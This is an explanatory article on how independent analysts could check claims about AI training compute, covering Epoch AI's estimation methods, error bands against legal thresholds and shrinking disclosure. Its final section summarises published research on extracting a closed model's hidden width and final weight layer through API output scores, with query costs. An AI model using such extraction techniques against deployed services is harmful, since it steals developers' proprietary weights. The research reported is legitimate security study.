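# Independent analysts as a check on claims about how AI models were trained

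## What is a third source, and whom would it check?

A third source is public analysis by people outside governments and treaty bodies. The two official sources are the claims of national intelligence services and the findings of a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body that inspects, monitors and reports. Several groups already estimate how large AI models are, how much computation went into them and where it took place. Nuclear analysts at think tanks have done similar work for decades with satellite images and public records.

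Suppose that a group of states has agreed to report every AI model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. State A announces that State B trained a model with about five times that many last spring, in an undeclared data centre. A will not show its evidence, because that would expose an informant. The agreement's secretariat has visited B's declared sites and reports no sign of such a run. Both statements could be true, since A is talking about a hidden site and the secretariat about declared ones. Newspaper readers, and other governments without spy satellites, have no evidence of their own with which to judge the accusation. Outside analysts could help if they found public evidence that bears on it, which would be a check on both A and the secretariat. No such agreement exists yet.

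### Models, weights and compute

A trained model is a file of numbers and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. Training produces the numbers. To train a language model, developers have the program predict the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, compare the prediction with the actual text, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The numbers being adjusted are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Their values at the end of training are the weights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful models, defines a weight in much the same way.

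Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access through their own service, so outsiders see only the answers of these closed models.

Each prediction and each adjustment consists of multiplications and additions. Their total over the whole of training is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The quantities are hard to picture, so a rough calculation helps. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP then needs

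$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or about 290,000 chip-days, which means 10,000 chips for a month. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for the same month. Analysts use this chip as a yardstick and express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

Legislators have based rules on these totals. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations for its developer. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to catch the most advanced models, and puts the cost of such a run in the tens of millions. California's threshold is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same threshold as California.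 Its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers.

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer knows roughly how much a run will use before starting it, whereas nobody knows in advance what the model will be able to do. A very large run also needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary and lets it designate a model that falls below the threshold.

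The Californian law counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other material changes. A modest run on top of someone else's very large model may therefore fall under the law, depending on model lineage, meaning whether one model was developed from the weights of another. The law also directs a state agency, when it recommends new definitions, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. But training compute is not among the things a developer must publish about a new model (release date, languages, intended uses, summaries of risk assessments and so on), so the public has no right to the figure that determines which developers are over the threshold.

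### What each source can see and publish

Intelligence services can see the most. They have their own satellites, intercepted communications, informants and hackers, and can use them without the consent of the state under suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI development, treats not needing consent as the main advantage of intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, since a secret project may still have to rent chips and hire people.

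Governments tend to release their conclusions and withhold the evidence, because publishing an intercepted call tells the other side which line to stop using. They also have an interest in the conclusion. In the early 2000s the United States and Britain made unfounded accusations that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons. The episode led a number of people outside government to take up this kind of research, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a workshop at Princeton University. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the findings of stronger ones. That may be the only realistic option, but the third government in the example above would still have to take another government's word.

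A secretariat has a legal right to enter the building. The two best-known secretariats are in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the result with what the state declared, and report to a board of governments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is preparing to verify compliance with a 1996 treaty that has not yet entered into force. It runs a worldwide network of sensors for seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces, and passes the data to its member states, which decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

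States would not give inspectors this kind of access if the inspectors talked afterwards about what they saw, so the IAEA keeps what its staff learn on site confidential and publishes mostly conclusions. Confidentiality would probably be a bigger problem for AI, because the weights an inspector might want to examine are themselves what a thief would want. A secretariat's findings are also limited to what its mandate covers. Iraq's undeclared nuclear work before 1991 went on for years, mostly outside the scope of the IAEA's standard inspections.

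The two official sources are also less separate than they look. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that member states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents on Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the agency has often learned of violations this way, and warns that giving an international body the power to spy would expose states to new risks. The arrangement is sensible, but if State A briefs the secretariat and the secretariat then repeats A's suspicion, the public has heard the same evidence twice. The secretariat's agreement adds little unless it finds evidence of its own.

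Independent analysts can use only material available to anyone: commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings, research papers, the answers of models on public sale, and the weights of models whose developers release them. Conclusions drawn from such material are called open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software. Because this material is available to anyone, the analysts can show all of their reasoning, and a critic who doubts an assumption can change it and see how that affects the answer.

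How much independent analysts can learn depends on how hard the party they are checking tries to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects open-source monitoring to work, if at all, against rule-breakers who are not covert. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates systems that a developer keeps secret and uses only internally as harder to monitor than those it offers to the public. An undeclared training run, which someone should have reported under an agreement, could easily produce such a secret system. Outsiders would then have no interface to query and no weights to examine, and could study only the building and its paper trail.

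### No inspectorate for AI

As of early December 2026, AI had no counterpart to the IAEA or the CTBTO. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a risk-management framework, which he said should include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop it within a year. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries, in a declaration led by Finland and Norway, urged states only to explore whether a new institution is needed.

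Existing bodies have other work. The UN's scientific panel on AI assembles evidence for governments. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, has held its first summit in Beijing. Delegates there discussed ethics, shared access to technology and military uses of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. In the United States, companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but the auditors will work for the companies.

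Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by authors from both countries and elsewhere, describes the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. Evidence on how outsiders and a secretariat work together in practice therefore has to come mainly from the nuclear field.

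### Who the outsiders are

On the AI side the work falls to a small number of groups, and the nuclear side has a longer list of which four matter most:

- Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes estimates of the training compute of AI models and tracks large AI data centres.
- University groups develop many of the methods of model forensics, which means inferring from a finished model how, on what and from what its developer trained it.
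- SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells analysis of chips and data centres.
- The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime bomb project founded in 1945, estimates the world's nuclear arsenals; in the 1990s its Public Eye programme pioneered the use of declassified and commercial satellite images.
- The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, studies enrichment plants and other nuclear sites, with Iran and North Korea prominent among its subjects.
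- The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, at the Middlebury Institute in California, analyses missile and nuclear programmes from satellite images, photographs and video.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, detects nuclear tests from seismic waves. It also serves as Norway's national data centre for the test-ban treaty, so it is only partly an outsider.

The idea that citizens should help police arms treaties dates from the first years of nuclear weapons. The Princeton workshop's report traces it to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard, while Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, credits Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman in the late 1950s. Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived the idea in 1992 and named it societal verification. He wanted a treaty clause that would give every citizen the right and legal duty to report violations by their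 own state to an international authority. He argued that instruments alone would never provide enough certainty in a world where a few hidden bombs could give one state enormous leverage. He could point to a 1958 poll in six countries, in which 84% of scientists and engineers and 69% of everyone else said they would report secret weapons work. A proposal for such a clause came up in the negotiation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it. Rotblat defined societal verification as monitoring by means other than technology and relied on insiders and neighbours, whereas a think tank that buys satellite pictures of a foreign site is using technology remotely. The workshop's report says today's groups have only a "family resemblance" to what he had in mind.

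### Three different jobs

Outside analysis can mean discovering something unreported, testing someone else's claim, or measuring a quantity. People who ask whether it "works" often conflate these jobs, though they call for different evidence and skill at one is poor evidence of skill at another. A seismologist may estimate the size of an underground explosion well but have no way to find an enrichment plant.

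Discovering a hidden training run is the hardest task. The analyst has no address or date to start from and has to watch every site that could hide a large run, most of which will turn out to be ordinary commercial data centres. Finding nothing proves very little unless the search covered nearly all of those sites.

Testing a claim is easier because the accuser has already said where to look. In the example, State A has named a season, a rough size and a kind of building. How much an outside search should then move a reader depends on how often such searches succeed. Write $H$ for "B made the run" and $N$ for "analysts searched and found nothing". The rule for updating odds is

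$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(\neg H \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(N \mid \neg H)}.$$

Suppose a reader thinks A is as likely to be right as wrong, and assume for simplicity that analysts never report a data centre that isn't there. If they would spot a real one of this size 80% of the time, an empty search multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.2, and the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. If they would spot it only 10% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 0.9, and the probability falls only to about 47%. The analysts would publish the same sentence in both cases, "we found no evidence of the site", so readers need to know the detection rate to interpret it. The most direct way to estimate that rate is from a record of past successes and misses.

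Measurement means estimating the size of something whose existence nobody disputes. A useful estimate comes with a confidence band, the range in which the true value should lie with a stated probability, commonly 90%. How narrow the band has to be depends on the rule at issue. Suppose a rule sets a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and outsiders can estimate training compute to within a factor of three either way. An estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP then has a band from about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{27}$, all of it above the limit, so the method is precise enough. An estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ has a band that starts at $5 \times 10^{25}$, below the limit, so analysts using the same method could not tell the public whether the developer broke the rule.

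## How do outsiders estimate the compute used to train a model?

The best-known public record of training compute is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. When a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch's staff copy it. Developers of the largest models seldom publish one, so the staff usually have to estimate it from other public information. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database, describes three methods. Analysts can count the operations that the training must have needed, multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, or infer the compute from the finished model's test scores. Epoch prefers counting operations when it has the information, because the other two methods need more guesswork.

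### Counting operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training on one token takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which software works out how to shift each parameter. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so it costs 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that. At each layer of the model the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

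$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T,$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. A developer who goes through the same text twice has to count it twice.

The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI also counts the operations more carefully, layer by layer, for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The detailed count is $7.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, while the short formula gives about $9.5 \times 10^{18}$, roughly a third too high. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, which contain many of this small model's parameters but require no arithmetic. These tables are a much smaller share of the total in a model thousands of times larger, so the short formula is more accurate there.

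A bigger source of error is the choice of $N$. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the parameters are divided into groups ("experts") and the model uses only a few groups for any one token. Only those active parameters do arithmetic, so $N$ should count only them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Using the larger number in the formula gives $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, while the estimate based on active parameters is about a third of the threshold.

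### Multiplying chips by time

If the token count is secret but something is known about the hardware, analysts can use

$$C = n \times t \times p \times u,$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time they ran, $p$ the peak speed of one chip and $u$ the utilisation, the share of that peak speed which went into useful arithmetic. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at 30 to 50%.

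The guide's worked example is an image model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training had taken roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. The V100's peak speed is $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP a second, and Epoch assumed 30% utilisation, which gives

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

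Epoch also had to assume the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a chip's peak speed is higher in a 16-bit format than in a 32-bit one.

Uncertainty about utilisation usually has a limited effect on the estimate for an ordinary run. If the true value lies between 30 and 50% and everything else is known, a guess in the middle puts the estimate off by at most about 30%. Published rates vary somewhat more widely. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects several, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google model. The number of chips and the length of the run matter more, and for closed models both are often only rumoured. Analysts can sometimes use cost instead. For Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price to get chip-hours.

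### Working back from test scores

When a developer publishes nothing about data or hardware, analysts can still estimate compute from scores on standard tests (benchmarks), because models trained with more compute tend to do better on them. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model whose compute is unknown, its analysts use each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then take the median over all the benchmarks.

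The analysts tested the method by leaving out models of known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its known compute. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP but was estimated at $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, and a Llama 3 model from Meta used $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ but was estimated at $2.0 \times 10^{25}$. In two of the seven tests, then, the method placed a model above the EU's threshold when its known compute was below it. The known values generally rest on details that the developers published, so they are not independent measurements.

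The method also tends to overestimate the compute used to train newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and scores well below it. Epoch tries to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was too new for the comparison.

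### DeepSeek-V3, worked both ways

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to apply two methods to the same run. DeepSeek did, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips.) Counting operations gives

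$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

An H800 performs at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in a 16-bit format. If all the chips had run at that speed for the whole time, they would have performed

$$(2.788 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \approx 9.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The first number is 33% of the second, which is inside the usual range for utilisation. The two halves of DeepSeek's account fit together.

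The utilisation estimate depends on which hours are counted and what chip speed is assumed. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final fine-tuning. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover neither stage, and leaving out those hours raises utilisation to 35%. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chips can run faster. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed, about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and estimates utilisation at 23%. That is low for a large run. Epoch AI attributes it to the model's mixture-of-experts design, which requires chips to exchange a lot of data. By the institute's calculation, one part of this traffic alone could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run if it had all gone over the slower network links.

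This check can expose a crude fabrication or a tenfold error, but not a modest understatement. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that training runs on H800s achieve 15 to 35% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, or of their peak 8-bit speed if the developer says it used that format. If a sceptic accepts anything from 15 to 50%, $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is compatible with any claim between about 1.8 and 6.2 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek's figure would have passed even if it had been twice as high.

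The utilisation check also cannot show that the inputs are honest, because the tokens and the hours come from the same document. If DeepSeek had really used 30 trillion tokens and 5.4 million chip-hours and had halved both before publishing, the implied utilisation would be almost exactly the same. The parameter count is better supported, since DeepSeek released the weights, and Epoch's analysts could confirm from the model's configuration file that the experts hold about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The token count has only indirect support. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a common rule for how much text suits a model of a given size, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens, and a formula that predicts 2.5 million chip-hours. Both figures are close to DeepSeek's claims, which makes the claims plausible but does not confirm them.

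The check also doesn't cover anything DeepSeek did outside this one run. The company states that its figures exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments, which can leave out a lot. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024, and over roughly the following year 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, had assumed that all the compute behind a model comes to 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The two results measure different things, since a company's research budget also pays for models it never releases, and Denain and Wu count dollars, which overstates research because experiments use chips less efficiently. Still, the newer figures suggest that final runs use only a small part of a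 developer's compute. heise online's *DeepSeek* relays reports that the company had access to tens of thousands of chips, some of them under a US export ban. That claim became a political dispute, which the arithmetic above might not settle even if it is correct.

### What an error band means for a legal limit

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to its database entries. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. An entry is Confident when the developer reported the figure or when the analysts had to guess only an ordinary utilisation rate. It is Speculative when they had to start from credible ranges for the hardware and the training time. The label describes the most uncertain of compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute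 figure is sometimes more certain than its label indicates.

Suppose Epoch estimates a model at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the law sets a limit of $10^{26}$. The estimate is half the limit, and a newspaper would probably report that the developer had complied. How likely is it that the true figure is over the limit anyway? Errors in these estimates are multiplicative, so it makes sense to treat the logarithm of the true value as normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate. If the 90% band is a factor of $k$ either way, the standard deviation in powers of ten is

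$$\sigma = \frac{\log_{10} k}{1.645},$$

and the chance that the true value exceeds a limit $L$, given an estimate $E$, is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_{10}(L/E)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $L/E = 2$, whose logarithm is 0.301.

| Label | 90% band | $\sigma$ | Chance that a model estimated at $5 \times 10^{25}$ is over $10^{26}$ | Estimate needed to be 95% sure that a model is over $10^{26}$ |
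|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 15% | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 31% | $10^{27}$ |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 37% | $3.1 \times 10^{27}$ |

The chance of a breach rises as the evidence gets worse, but only because a vaguer estimate moves every probability towards 50%, so 37% is not stronger grounds for suspicion than 15%. Still, a regulator who opened an inquiry whenever the chance passed 30% would mostly pick out developers who publish little, which might not be a bad policy.

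The last column matters more for an accusation. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the largest publicly estimated training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A Speculative estimate would have to be six times that size before outsiders could say with 95% confidence that a developer had passed the Californian limit. If the developer of a closed model discloses nothing, outsiders can use this method to question its compliance but will rarely be able to determine whether it complied.

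### Closed models and shrinking disclosure

Outsiders often have only rough estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, compiled around mid-2025, has 33 entries. Nine have a high-precision label, and none of those is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight have no compute figure, only a judgement that the model must be above the threshold, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

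OpenAI has disclosed less over time about the compute used to train its models. In 2020 it gave chip-days for its image model. For GPT-4, released in 2023, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and duration to estimate $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch's guide names GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry, although the list of large models calls the same estimate "low-precision". Using the Speculative error band, there is only about a 64% chance that GPT-4 exceeded the EU's threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than \$100 million but gave no detailed figures, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Epoch had no data from which to calculate the training compute of o1 and o3, the reasoning models that followed.

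Anthropic's disclosures are similarly limited. Comments from the company suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training used between $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The top of that range equals California's limit.

Epoch has since revised some of these figures, as shown by a comparison with *Power & grid demand*, an undated third-party web page. The later figures below are approximate because that page gives values from Epoch's database as rounded powers of ten.

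| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | How Epoch AI made it | Later value in the copied database (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Benchmark scores | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Grok 3 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | Training time, available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |

The change to GPT-4.5 is by far the larger one. Epoch AI first inferred its compute from benchmark scores. It later got better evidence about the cluster, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Combining the two low ends with 30% utilisation gives about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and combining the two high ends with 50% gives about $7 \times 10^{26}$. *Power & grid demand* gives a value inside that range that is six times the first estimate. The new value is four times the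 Californian limit, whereas the old one was below it. OpenAI has confirmed neither number, so the new estimate may also be wrong, but a sixfold change is outside the 90% range that Epoch found when it tested the benchmark method.

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute by starting from what it knew of Grok 3's training and assuming how far xAI had scaled it up, using public statements that it describes as "often vague". The result was 246 million H100-hours. Chips running at full 16-bit speed for that long would perform $8.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the published estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ implies 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch AI's usual range. Perhaps xAI used a faster number format or ran its chips unusually well, or perhaps either the chip-hours or the FLOP estimate is wrong. Nobody outside the company can tell.

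Company filings may make up for some of the lost disclosure. MiniMax and Z.ai had to reveal their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which allowed Denain and Wu to calculate the proportions given earlier. They expect similar data if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. A prospectus probably deserves more trust than a chief executive's offhand remark, since misleading investors can have legal consequences. But it covers a company's spending over a year or so and doesn't give the number of operations in a particular training run.

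### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The methods described so far work best when nearly all the compute goes into pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. The training that follows, called post-training, used to take very little compute. In DeepSeek-V3 it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Around September 2024, developers began to scale up a kind of post-training that uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model writes many answers to a question, software grades them, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, so Epoch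 AI did not expect the pace to last much beyond a year.

Counting operations gets harder because there is no longer a fixed body of text to count. The model generates its own training material, and how much it generates depends on settings that developers rarely publish. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 by this method and released in January 2025, shows what that does to an estimate. Epoch AI calculated the cost of the main phase as

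$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx S \times B \times G \times L \times 8N,$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps, $B$ the number of questions in each step, $G$ the number of answers to each question, $L$ the average length of an answer in tokens and $N$ the number of active parameters. The factor is 8 instead of 6 because V3's design makes long answers more expensive to generate. The analysts could read $S$ (about 8,000) and $L$ (about 4,000) off the published charts. They took $B = 1{,}024$ and $G = 64$ from DeepSeek's earlier work, because the R1 paper did not give them. That makes about 2 trillion generated tokens and $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining. They put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at around \$1 million and warned that if $B$ had been 512, the estimate for this phase would be twice too high.

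This is one of the few cases in which a developer later published its own figure. DeepSeek put the cost at \$294,000 in a *Nature* paper, TechSpot reported. If that number is right and covers the same work, Epoch's estimate was about 3.4 times too high. Both conditions are uncertain. Outside experts doubted the low total, and TechSpot also reports that training took 80 hours on 512 H800s, or about 41,000 chip-hours. At the \$2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used for V3, that comes to \$82,000, so the 80 hours probably describe only one stage. The comparison still gives a rough measure of error, since a careful estimate of the reinforcement learning was off by slightly more than a factor of three even with the model's weights, a paper on the training and a developer more open than most.

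The hardware method is less reliable for reinforcement learning because utilisation is much harder to guess. Generating answers uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Between 1% and 20%, the compute estimated from the same number of chip-hours could differ by a factor of 20, whereas the usual range for pretraining spans less than a factor of two.

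Estimating training compute from benchmark scores is least reliable for reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that newer techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, so curves based on older models would give estimates that are far too high. Reasoning models also use extra compute on each question during a test, which raises their scores without further training. Epoch AI therefore does not apply the method to them.

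Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and the newsletter Transformer notes that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch argued that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had instead done heavy post-training on a smaller model, and so used less compute in total than for GPT-4.5. The copied database lists GPT-5 at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a sixteenth of what the old pattern implies. For that figure, the threshold calculation gives a 25%, 37% or 41% chance that GPT-5 was over the Californian limit, depending on which of the three labels the figure deserves.

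Estimates also depend on which compute is counted. Epoch's guide puts the compute for fine-tuning in a separate column, while California's law adds it to that of the original run, so a reader who wants to compare an entry with the legal limit may have to add two numbers. Epoch also points out that a developer could use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the small one's. Honest analysts could answer differently and publish very different totals.

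### The gap in 2026

No estimate with a published method appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated that around 30 models would exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027. The estimates cited here put four above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ is labelled Speculative. Epoch AI's database covers only announced models, so an undeclared training run would not appear in it.

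One response has been to estimate a developer's total computing capacity instead of the compute used to train a particular model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers. Outsiders have more evidence about capacity, because data centres and chip purchases are harder to hide than a token count. But capacity only puts an upper bound on the size of a training run. A developer with a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about three days, so its capacity is almost no help in judging whether a particular run passed that limit. The same run would take a developer with 1,000 H100-equivalents nearly eight years, so outsiders could rule it out.

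## What does a closed model's public interface reveal about its size?

Counting the operations in a training run requires the model's parameter count, which the developers of the leading closed models keep secret. But customers can send these models as many questions as they can pay for through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Outsiders have tried to infer a model's size from the scores returned with its answers, the price and speed of the service, and how many obscure facts the model gets right.

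### Output scores

A language model's last step is a multiplication. By then the earlier layers have turned the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's hidden width. The software multiplies the list by a table of weights to get one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The multiplication is

$$z = W h,$$

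where $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers, $W$ has one row for each token and $d$ columns, and $z$ contains the scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while Meta's first Llama models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, so each answer comes with five scores. All the answers lie on one flat plane in five-dimensional space, and anyone who has seen two different answers can write a third as a combination of them. An outsider can find the width by counting how many answers it takes before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. In real data, rounding errors make every answer look slightly new, so analysts measure how much each extra direction contributes and look for the point where the contributions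 drop sharply. Companies usually return probabilities instead of raw scores, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proved that the conversion preserves this structure.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the idea on six open-weight models. For five of them, the estimated width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 rather than 768, because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions. The team then found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's commercial models ada and babbage, at a cost of about \$1 and \$2 in queries. Copying the whole final table of weights for both models cost less than \$20. OpenAI confirmed both widths. It also confirmed the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which the queries cost \$200 and \$800,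 but asked the team not to publish those numbers. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the widths OpenAI confirmed for that model are unpublished, the public still can't tell whether 4,096 is correct.

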